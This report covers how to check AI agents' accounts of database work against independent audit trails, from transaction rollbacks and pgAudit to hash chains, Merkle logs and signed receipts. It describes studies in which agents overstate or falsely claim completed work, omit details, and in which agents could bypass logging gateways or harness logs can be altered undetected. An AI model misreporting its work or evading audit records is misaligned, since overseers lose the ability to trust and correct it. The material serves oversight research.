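# Verifying what AI agents did to data systems with independent audit trails

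## What has to be confirmed, and what makes a record independent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop. Many agents work with data, for example by looking up customer records, correcting entries, moving files or running reports. Afterward, the agent usually gives the user a summary of what it read and changed. This summary may describe a change that never reached the database, or leave out one that did. Verification with independent audit trails means checking the summary against records that the agent played no part in writing.

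Financial auditors have long checked for omissions in a company's books by starting from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this method to agents and identifies the main obstacle, which is that by default nothing outside the agent's own log records each of its actions. Whether something else could record them all depends on what the agent's requests pass through on their way to the data.

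### The path of one request

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example in which a company wants an agent to change invoice 4711 from *pending* to *paid*. The invoice is stored in a data system, which here means a database, data warehouse, file store or service that holds the data an agent reads or changes.

The model produces only text, so it cannot access the database directly. A separate program, the harness, runs the agent. It passes messages to the model, carries out the model's requests, returns the results and usually writes the log. For the invoice, the harness sends the task to the model, often over the internet to the company that hosts it, which can keep its own copy of the exchange. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "run this query" with the query attached. The invoice is still unchanged at this point. The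 harness may execute the call, refuse it or ask a person first, and its log contains whatever its developers chose to record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one.

The tool then turns the tool call into a database command, here a line of SQL. It may run inside the harness or as a separate server with its own log. To send the command, the tool makes a system call to the operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a machine's files and network connections. A monitor in the kernel can record which process opened a connection and to what address. The command then crosses the network, perhaps through a gateway, whose operator can also log it.

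The database server checks the login, parses the command and executes it. It can write an entry in its audit log, the data system's own record of the statements or requests it received and the accounts that sent them. It also writes the change to a transaction log so that it can recover after a crash. The server may do more than the agent asked for. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, a trigger, which is a stored rule that fires on certain changes, inserts a notification row that appears nowhere in the tool call.

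The server's response can also get lost on its way back to the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a remote payment service that may have accepted a request although its response never arrives. The agent's side then cannot tell whether the payment went through, and retrying may cause a second payment. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that operate computers, points out that an access log can show that a server returned a value without proving that the value reached the agent.

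If the operators have set up distributed tracing, each service along the way also records a span, which is a record of one timed operation. It also passes on an identifier, called the trace context, so that someone can later join the spans into one trace.

### Five questions about one action

Somebody who asks "did the agent update the invoice?" may want to know any of these things:

- Did the agent request the action?
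- Did the data system execute it?
- Did the effect last?
- Who or what caused it?
- Is the record complete?

A tool call in a log is evidence that the agent requested an action, but not that the action was carried out. The harness may have refused the call, the network may have failed, or the database may have rejected the login.

Whether the effect lasts matters only for a write, an operation that inserts, changes or deletes stored data. A read returns data without changing it, so the points to confirm are that it ran and which state of the data it ran against. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) argues that the database itself has to record which state was read, because software between the agent and the database cannot recover a state that the database has discarded.

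Whether a database keeps a write depends on the write's transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as one unit, keeping all of them or none. A commit ends the transaction and makes its changes permanent, while a rollback ends it and discards them. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, every statement runs inside a transaction. According to the PostgreSQL tutorial, a statement sent on its own gets an implicit beginning and, if it succeeds, an implicit commit. Some client libraries also open and commit transactions automatically, so a person reading the tool's code may not see where a transaction begins and ends.

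Suppose the agent's session runs as follows:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 4711;
SELECT status FROM invoices WHERE id = 4711;   -- paid
ROLLBACK;
SELECT status FROM invoices WHERE id = 4711;   -- pending
```

The agent requested the UPDATE, the database executed it, and a query inside the same transaction returned the new status. The transaction was then rolled back, so the invoice is still pending. Appwrite, a software platform, describes a similar case with a DELETE in its documentation and notes that the change looks real inside the transaction, but only to that connection. An agent can therefore check its own work, get a correct answer, and still make a false report because the rollback came after the check.

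A transaction can be rolled back without anyone typing ROLLBACK. The connection may drop before the commit, or another program may reject the change. EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, holds the transaction open and compares its changes with what the application approved. When it finds the stray notification row, it rolls back both the notification and the invoice update.

The audit log may not settle the matter either. pgAudit is an extension that adds detailed audit logging to PostgreSQL. With logging of writes switched on, it would produce an entry of this form for the session above:

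```
AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,WRITE,UPDATE,,,UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 4711,<not logged>
```

The final field would hold the statement's parameters. The line doesn't show the rollback. pgAudit's *Caveats* page explains that the extension logs a statement when it executes, so an entry may exist even if the transaction was later rolled back. Users argued over whether this is a fault in *Best Tool for PostgreSQL Auditing and Storing Audit Logs Separately*, a PostgreSQL mailing-list thread from April 2025. One wrote that auditors care a lot about the difference between a statement that happened and one that didn't. Another replied that the DELETE under discussion had completed successfully, whether or not it was rolled back. Both are right, because the first was asking whether the effect lasted and the second was answering whether the database had executed the statement.

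Attribution means linking an effect to the agent, session or tool call that caused it. This is difficult because a database records accounts, and several agents and people may share one. In a constructed example from Zhao, a mail gateway shows four external messages with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's log holds three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which without a further record, such as one that identifies the sending program. Delegation also makes attribution harder. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent handing a task to a second, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log holds the second agent's call but doesn't show where the task came from.

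Completeness is a property of the record, not of the action. A record can be incomplete because entries are missing or because they have too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query's arguments and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. Their list of auditor's questions starts with "what happened?" and goes on to context, compliance with policy, responsibility and the trustworthiness of the evidence. For a database, "what happened?" is too broad a question, because a request may not be executed and an execution may not make a lasting change, as in the invoice example.

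### What makes a record independent

A record can confirm or refute an agent's account only if neither the agent nor its harness could have shaped the record. That depends on who writes the record, who can alter it afterwards, and whether the agent can bypass the point where its actions are recorded.

A harness log is not independent, because the program under examination writes it. Many such logs are also easy to alter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log in a plain-text JSON file, which malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite.

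Bypass is easier to overlook because it leaves the record intact. Suppose a company routes an agent's queries through a logging gateway, but the agent also has a command line on a machine where a configuration file contains the database password. The agent could connect to the database directly, and its query would be missing from the gateway's log even though nobody had tampered with it. Zhao proves that if adding a forbidden action to the history would leave every independent record unchanged, no sound method can conclude from those records that the agent obeyed the rule, because they would look the same if it had not. Dai and colleagues prevented bypass in 84 of their test runs by confining each run to an isolated network whose only exit was a logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of those runs.

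A record is independent only in relation to a particular party, so independence is also a matter of degree. A database audit log is independent of an agent that logs in with an ordinary account and has no other route to the data, because the server writes the log and the agent cannot edit it. The same log is not independent of the database administrator. pgAudit's *Open Source PostgreSQL Audit Logging* page states that only a superuser, an account with unrestricted rights, may change the logging settings, and that the extension cannot reliably audit superusers. An administrator could switch logging off, run a statement and switch logging back on, and so could an agent whose operator has given it the administrator's password for convenience. The log file would look the same, but it would be much weaker evidence of what that agent did.

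Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, which guards against a dishonest harness, but the operator who runs the test still controls the ledger. They therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs and found that each matched the ledger byte for byte. An operator cannot rewrite a copy that another company holds, though the provider's copies cover only the traffic with the model and not what the tools then did. In Zhao's email example, the agent's log, the log of approvals and the gateway's log have three different writers, which is enough to catch the agent out, but all three belong to one firm and would not reassure an outsider who suspects it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), states more generally that a record without protection against later changes is only as trustworthy as the party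 holding it.

None of this guarantees accuracy. An independent writer can make mistakes or lose data, and pgAudit's developers describe their own logging as best-effort.

### When a missing record means something

An entry from an independent writer is good evidence that the recorded event happened, but a missing entry is only evidence that an action did not happen if the record would have captured it.

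pgAudit's documentation contains a neat illustration. A user switches on logging for reads and for changes to table structure, then creates a table, inserts a row and reads it back. The log shows the creation and the read. It shows no insert, because nobody had switched on logging for writes. By default the extension's session log covers no class of statement at all, so an empty log may mean only that nobody configured it. Even with the right settings, pgAudit can lose the entry for a committed transaction if the server crashes or the disk that holds the log fills up. Before reading anything into a gap, then, a checker has to establish which settings were in force, whether the log covered that account, whether the file survived whole and whether the agent had another way in. How much the gap then counts against the action depends on how likely the record was to catch it, which one can calculate.

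In Zhao's example, a firm requires a logged approval for every external email with an attachment, and two such emails have none. For the first, the approval log is complete for the relevant period, so the missing entry establishes a violation. For the second, the approval log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao writes that reporting a violation there would be an error because the "absence is in the record and may not be in the world".

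Claims about an agent differ in how much evidence they need. One trustworthy, correctly attributed entry of a write is enough to refute the claim "the agent never wrote to the payroll table", but supporting it requires a record that would have caught every such write.

### The kinds of record

Besides the logs along the invoice's path, there are receipts, which are signed statements that a request arrived or that the signer carried it out. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains their basic limit, which is that a valid signature shows who produced a statement but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. The main kinds of record can show the following about the five questions, provided that each is switched on and works as designed.

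| Record | Requested? | Executed? | Effect lasted? | Who caused it? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report and harness log | Yes, on the harness's word | Only as the tool's reply reported it | No | Session and tool call, on the harness's word | Not from the log alone |
| Signed receipt | Yes, if the signer saw the request | Only if the signer carried it out | Only if signed after the commit | The credential used | No |
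| Database audit log | The statement as it arrived | Yes | Not unless it also records commits | The account, seldom the agent | For the accounts and statement types it covers |
| Transaction log and stored data | No | Writes only | Yes | Seldom | For committed writes, while the log survives |
| Distributed trace | Yes, if the harness takes part | Yes, for services that record spans | No | Yes, if every service passes on the trace context | No |
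| Kernel-level monitoring | Partly: it shows that a process sent data | Local file operations; for a remote database, only the connection | No | The process | For the events it watches on that machine |

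## How far agents' own reports and logs can be trusted

An agent's closing report is usually the first account of its work that anyone reads, and often the only one. Readers who doubt it then turn to the harness's log. Several studies from 2026 measured how often these two records mislead readers. Most of these studies used programming tasks, so applying their results to databases requires some care.

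### Claims that go beyond the work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied inaccurate reports that agents gave in ordinary use. They started with 1,221 passages that an earlier research team had marked as inaccurate self-reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, and compared each claim with the session's transcript, which contains the agent's commands and edits and the resulting output.

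The transcripts were enough to classify 339 claims. In 235 of these (69.3%), the agent had overstated what its work achieved. It misdescribed an observation, such as a count or the result of a check, in 45 claims, gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation in 42, and credited real work to the wrong place or version in 28. A few claims belong to more than one group. Users had caught all of these errors, so the figures describe how reports go wrong but not how often.

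One of the overstated claims came from a database migration, a scripted change to a database's structure. The task required newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests that compared the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." However, if a table's primary or foreign key already spanned several columns, the agent's code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes existed, so any missing indexes on that table would not have been added.

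In another session, a user complained of errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before other programs tried to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine behind the new calls had discarded all the SQL it received because each piece began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, so a reviewer who looked only for the edit would have found it. Listing the tables in the database would have shown that they were still missing.

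To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 other sessions and took one report from each where possible, which gave them 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the transcript contradicted it or if it went further than the transcript supported, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The sessions all come from public repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and the rate may differ in company codebases.

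### What reports leave out

A report can also be accurate and still omit what its reader needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues with hidden tests. Each session had four stages, in which the agent investigated the problem, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risks. After each stage, the researchers extracted facts such as failed attempts, decisions and open risks from the full session record and turned them into questions, for a total of 4,799 usable questions.

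A model then answered the same questions from different material, and a separate model graded the answers, allowing partial credit. The researchers also asked the agent itself these questions in an isolated copy of its session.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent, when asked directly | 93.6% |
| Full record of the session | 92.7% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
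| The agent's reports to the user | 52.0% |

The agents could therefore supply most of this information when asked, but their reports contained only about half of it. Even in the 30 tasks where the hidden tests confirmed the fix, reports trailed the full record by 34.8 points at the final stage, although agents were explicitly asked about remaining risks at that stage.

Some facts were missing from the agents' reports altogether. In one session on Django, a web framework, the agent discovered that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices if the site used certain custom user models. Its progress reports did not describe this condition. More often, according to two human annotators, the agent had mentioned the matter in too little detail to answer a question about it. In another Django session, the agent wrote two test scripts. One captured the environment variables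 passed to a stand-in for psql, PostgreSQL's command-line client, and the other opened a database shell with and without a password. The report mentioned a fake psql test but did not name the scripts or explain how they differed.

The 52.0% figure depends on what the researchers chose to ask, and a report that answered all 4,799 questions would be far too long to read. But the gap was still 36.1 points on a sample of questions that two models had independently judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Scores rose by only about eight points when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at the same length.

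When an agent's report on data work leaves out details, a reviewer can ask the agent which tables it changed, how many rows each statement affected and whether it committed the transaction. The answers should recover much of what the report left out, but they are still the agent's own account, and an agent that is wrong about its work may repeat the mistake.

### False reports of completion

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) studied whether models can tell a harness how far a task has progressed, which many harnesses rely on to decide when to stop. In one set of tests, the researchers asked models again about tasks they had wrongly reported as complete, and all 820 answers repeated the error. When a model had only left out its status report, a direct question produced the correct status 98% of the time.

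Their main test of false completion used scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks with two steps, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. The first step had succeeded, but the second had not happened. Nine models, each with its own serving configuration, falsely reported completion in 6.2% of responses overall. The researchers then removed the tool needed for the second step and, at the same time, added a field stating that another system would handle it. False completion rose to 64.4%, although the second step still had not happened. The rate rose for every model, by between 9 and 88 percentage points.

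The models may still have understood the state of the task correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do, which would be a sensible reading once another system has taken over. In a follow-up that varied the conditions separately, removing the tool and reassigning the step each increased false completion. Data work is often divided between systems, as when an agent prepares a change that a nightly job is supposed to apply. If the agent then reports completion, somebody still has to check whether the job ran, whatever the agent meant by the report.

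Models can also report that they have not acted when they have. The same researchers added a status tag to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated telecom and retail customers, and worked out the correct tag from the state of the simulated system. Halfway through telecom tasks, two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, gave the correct tag only 6 to 12% of the time, compared with 87 to 89% once the task was complete. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags indicated that the agent had not yet acted when it had already changed something. An agent that makes this mistake with a database would under-report its writes.

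OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly identified the current stage of the task at every mid-task point, once the researchers removed formatting that their scoring program could not read. After the task was complete, it was right only 48.1% of the time, and every error named an earlier stage. Someone acting on such an error might rerun a finished job, and repeating a payment or an insert can do more harm than leaving it undone.

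### How far the findings carry over to databases

The figures from Yang and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues come from programming, while those from Wang and colleagues come from scripted or simulated service tasks. None of the three studies was designed to measure how often an agent misreports a query or an update on a production database.

The closest evidence is a workshop paper by Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which compares agents' claims of completion with the state of their environment. One of its two test suites, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in personal apps and judges the outcome by the state of a database, regardless of what the agent wrote. Among the agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failed tasks were false successes, in which the agent signalled that it had finished but the database showed that it had not. In these cases, agents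 read the data, changed nothing and then claimed to be done. Language models acting as judges could hardly tell these runs from real successes, because they took long and complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. The best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Similar contradictions have occurred outside fixed benchmarks. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, file systems and command-line access, and some of the researchers tried to make them misbehave. In several case studies, agents reported that a task was complete, but the state of the system contradicted the report. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

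The kinds of error probably carry over to databases better than the rates do. Overstated completeness was the most common type that Yang and colleagues found, and a database agent could make the same error by reporting that it corrected every record in a table when its condition matched only some of them. False reports might be rarer in database work, because a claim that invoice 4711 is now paid is much narrower than a claim that a program works, and the agent can check it with a single query. But an UPDATE that matches no rows finishes without an error, and a rollback can undo a change after the agent has checked it. Because these factors could shift the rate in either direction, there is no sound way to turn the 37.24% into a rate for database work.

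A wrong report can also become stored data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user it could see the details of a flight reservation, although it had not taken the page snapshot that would have shown them. It then created two calendar events containing a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed". Checking the calendar would confirm the agent's report that it had created both events, but the record contains no evidence that the agent had read the details it put in them.

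### What the harness writes down

When a report is in doubt, the usual next step is to compare it with the harness's log, and a program can do much of this work. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. Both methods treat the transcript as accurate, as did the researchers who labelled the claims, so the detector cannot identify anything the harness left out or recorded wrongly.

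*Hearsay*, a September 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, examines this weakness. Its title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. The researchers searched the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that someone who was not present at the run could check without trusting the program that ran the agent.

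They found none in any of the sixteen frameworks. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three had only their own logs, which the program adds entries to but never edits or deletes. One of the three also computes a checksum over its log. A stricter grading of the session records put fourteen frameworks in the lowest class, which is for programs that keep no lasting record or that rewrite or delete it in normal operation.

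Language models judged the frameworks in this audit. A model had to quote a file and line number for every verdict, and the majority of three separate passes decided each one. A second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. Two people re-judged a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with the model on 26 of 33, just under the researchers' minimum of 80%. They did not re-judge the verdicts on checkable records, so that finding has no direct human confirmation. The audit did not cover closed-source products such as Claude Code.

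The lack of outside checks matters more because agents' logs are not always complete. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, or sends a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, but saves neither the rejected reply nor its own rejection message. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5 and found tool calls missing from its log in 19 of 28 runs. They noticed only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

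SWE-agent did not carry out the refused calls, so leaving them out of the log hides no changes to data. But it does hide some of what the agent tried to do. If one of three simultaneous calls had been a command to delete a table, the saved record would not show it, and a reviewer would have no reason to ask about it.

### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a faulty log from its contents alone, without an outside record. They had five harnesses carry out fourteen short programming tasks, twice each, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Eight of the tasks recreated failures from real production systems with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers repeated the runs with models from two other companies, but most of the reader tests used the 140 Claude runs.

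The readers were Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a panel of human volunteers. For each run, a reader received the harness's record, the output of a failing test before the run and the changes to the code after it. The researchers had produced the test output and the list of code changes themselves. The reader then had to describe the agent's steps, name the software fault and decide whether anyone had altered the record.

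The models found the fault far more often when they had the log. With it, Claude named the fault in 91% of the runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%.

They were much worse at judging where that information came from. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answer and state whether they were corroborated, meaning that they rested on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then labelled the same passages by author. Claude classed 87% of its quotations as corroborated, while the rule classed 69% that way. The two figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Even the rule was lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from text written outside the harness, all of it in the two items that the researchers had supplied. A company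 that has a model review its agents' logs may well get the right diagnosis but overestimate how much independent evidence supports it.

To study tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and changed each copy in one way, by removing an entry, rewording one, or adding one for an event that never happened. The readers saw the copies and the originals separately.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
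|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini catches 85% of altered logs but also raises many false alarms. At these rates, if 100 out of 1,000 logs had been altered, Gemini would flag about 85 of them along with 375 untouched logs, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. Claude would flag about 49 altered logs and 47 untouched ones. Its alarms would be worth following up, but it would miss about half of the tampering. This is why Dai and colleagues conclude that the best reader catches only about half of the alterations.

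Most readers found missing entries harder to notice than invented ones. Claude flagged 66% of the records with an invented entry but 39% of those with an entry removed, and DeepSeek flagged 80% and 22%. In a further test, a harness left out one of the model's replies as it wrote its log, and its own hash chain did not detect the omission. When asked directly whether the log was faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 incomplete logs and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek said no for 8 of the incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so its rejections were not evidence that a reply was missing.

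The researchers revised their alteration method until a version of Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy with both versions side by side, although a DeepSeek model still did somewhat better than chance. Cruder tampering would be easier to catch. The runs were also short, at seven minutes or less, and all involved programming. A log of database work might give readers more signs of tampering, such as a row count that does not fit the next query, but nobody has tested this.

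### What the harness log alone can supply

Despite these faults, most of the logs that Dai and colleagues studied were sound. They compared 365 unaltered records with their outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Transcripts were also useful as evidence against the agents. Yang and colleagues used them to determine the nature of the error in 339 of the 395 disputed claims they set out to classify. In the other 56, the records did not establish the state of the work.

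The harness log also contains information that the data system never receives. A database audit log may show an update to invoice 4711, but not the user's instruction, the agent's stated reason for the change or the tool call that led to it. The tool may have accepted an invoice number and a short explanation but passed on only a line of SQL. Unless the model's provider has kept a copy of the exchange, only the harness's records contain the original arguments and the stated reason. Those records also let a checker match the database entry to a particular session.

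Auditors can reasonably treat an agent's log as a detailed list of things to check. When the log records an update, they can use the table, row and time in the entry to look it up in the database's own records. If those records match the entry, the agent's stated purpose for the update becomes more useful, although it is still only what the agent wrote. Auditors can't use the log to find actions it omits.

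### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will make some of these logs compulsory for high-risk AI systems. This category includes listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants in a company's database could fall under these rules, but one that only corrects invoices normally would not.

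Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need to monitor the system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places a matching duty on deployers.

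These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The three articles cover the existence of logs, the events that logs should help to trace and how long companies must keep them. They don't specify who writes the entries or whether an outsider must be able to verify them, so a company could comply with a log that only its own harness writes. Dai and colleagues cite the Act as an example of regulation that increasingly requires records of what agents do.

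## What signatures, hash chains and receipts prove

Readers often miss changes to a log, so many proposals use cryptography to make them detectable. A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it, and a signature ties a statement, such as a receipt, to the holder of a key. Both can reveal later changes, but their value as evidence depends on who wrote the statement.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

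A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain uses these properties to tie each entry to everything before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here r_i is the text of entry i, h_i is the digest stored with it, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so h_0 is a fixed starting value.

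Suppose a harness logs three entries, and someone later changes the invoice number in the second from 4711 to 4712. The digests below are invented and four characters long.

| Entry | Text | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 4711 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Set invoice 4711 to paid (now 4712) | c21e | 9d05 |
| 3 | Close the session | 70b4 | e81f |

A checker recomputes the digests from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones. The second digest no longer matches because its text has changed. The third doesn't match either, even though its text is unchanged, because its input includes the second digest.

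To hide the edit, the person would have to replace c21e and 70b4 with the recomputed values. Anyone who can write to the log can do this easily, because the hash function is public and needs no secret. The altered log would then pass the check, and only someone who had kept a copy of 70b4 could tell that it had changed.

### What a valid chain does not rule out

Someone could also delete the third entry together with its digest, and the first two would still form a valid chain. A chain cannot show that the entries are true or that the harness logged everything, because the harness computes each digest from whatever it wrote.

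Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding harness to which they added a hash chain. The omitted replies described earlier came from 14 runs of this experiment. In another 14, the researchers made aider add a sentence the model had never produced, such as a closing report that the tests passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a record kept outside the harness revealed the falsehood in each one.

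The invented sentences could also mislead a reader. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in those 14 runs, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time, but it flagged all 14 logs when they asked directly whether each was faithful.

Signing the digests limits who can rewrite a log without detection. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so an outsider who gets the log file but not the private key can't produce a new chain that passes. But a harness that signs its own entries can sign false ones, and an operator who controls the key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

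### Putting the digest out of the owner's reach

An owner can't quietly rewrite or shorten a log if somebody else has kept its latest digest. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper on sealed records of agent runs, traces the idea of linking hashes to Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta, who proposed it in 1991 for time-stamping documents.

A log's owner can send its latest digest to an outside time-stamping service, which signs the digest together with the time without receiving the log. If the service stamped 70b4 at 14:00, an auditor who has that stamp can reject a rewritten log that ends in e81f, or a log cut back to two entries, because neither contains 70b4. Entries written after 14:00 remain unprotected until the next stamp. An owner could also have two versions of the log stamped and later show whichever is more convenient.

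Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1999) designed a scheme to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes the log. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a one-way calculation, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the current key and can't forge the morning's entries, but can still write false entries from noon onwards. A dishonest owner who kept the first key could also recompute the later keys and forge entries.

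Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recomputing thousands of others. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009) showed how to make this efficient with a log built on a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single digest remains. For four entries with digests a, b, c and d, this final digest, the root, is:

```
root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )
```

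To prove that c is in the log, the log's operator supplies d and H(a || b), and the checker computes the root from these and c. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 digests. Another kind of proof shows that a newer root still covers every earlier entry unchanged. An operator who had dropped or edited an entry could not produce this proof. Certificate Transparency, the public record of website security certificates, uses such logs at internet scale.

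The operator of a Merkle log could still show an auditor one root and everyone else another. Independent witnesses guard against this by signing a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If auditors accept only roots with enough witness signatures, the operator can't maintain two versions of the log without the witnesses' help.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined several of these methods for agents. Their recorder chains every event, groups the events into batches, and computes a Merkle root M_t for batch t. It then links the batches and publishes only the result, R_t, on a public blockchain:

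```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event. Publishing events in batches of 100 cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, based on transactions on a test network. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worthwhile only when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite.

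They also say that completeness is not one of their goals. The recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event. A later timestamp or witness can't correct an entry that was false from the start.

### Receipts signed by the agent's runtime

Receipts protect individual actions, and their value depends heavily on who signs them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's runtime, or harness, signs them. After executing a tool call, the runtime creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results, selected facts from the output and the time. It signs the receipt with HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID but never the key, so it can't invent a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

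The model then writes its answer, labels each claim by its source (for example, direct tool output or inference) and cites a receipt. A program checks the claims before the user sees them. If the agent reports three overdue invoices, the program finds the cited receipt, verifies its signature and compares the claim with the recorded number of results. If the agent reports none, the program checks that the tool returned an empty list.

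Basu tested the system on 1,200 synthetic responses with inserted errors and 600 without, in four languages. The table compares the system with a classifier that looked for signs of error in the response itself.

| Inserted error | Caught with receipts | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
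| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

The receipt system wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added less than 15 milliseconds to each. Basu gives its overall detection rate as 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87%, and the two figures should match because each type has the same number of cases. The errors are artificial, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler.

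The scheme assumes that the runtime signs receipts only for calls it made and keeps its key secret. It guards against a model that misreports its tool calls, but whoever controls the runtime could sign a receipt for a call that never happened. Checking an HMAC also takes the same key as creating one, so an outside auditor who could verify these receipts could also forge them, which makes them poor evidence in a dispute between two companies.

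Basu writes that altering the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the signature formula in the paper covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two digests and the time. Somebody who could edit stored receipts could therefore change a result count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still verify. Only a comparison with the original output would expose the change.

Even an accurate receipt covers only what the runtime observed. For invoice 4711, a receipt could prove that the database tool reported one updated row, but not that the update persisted.

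### Receipts signed by the receiving service

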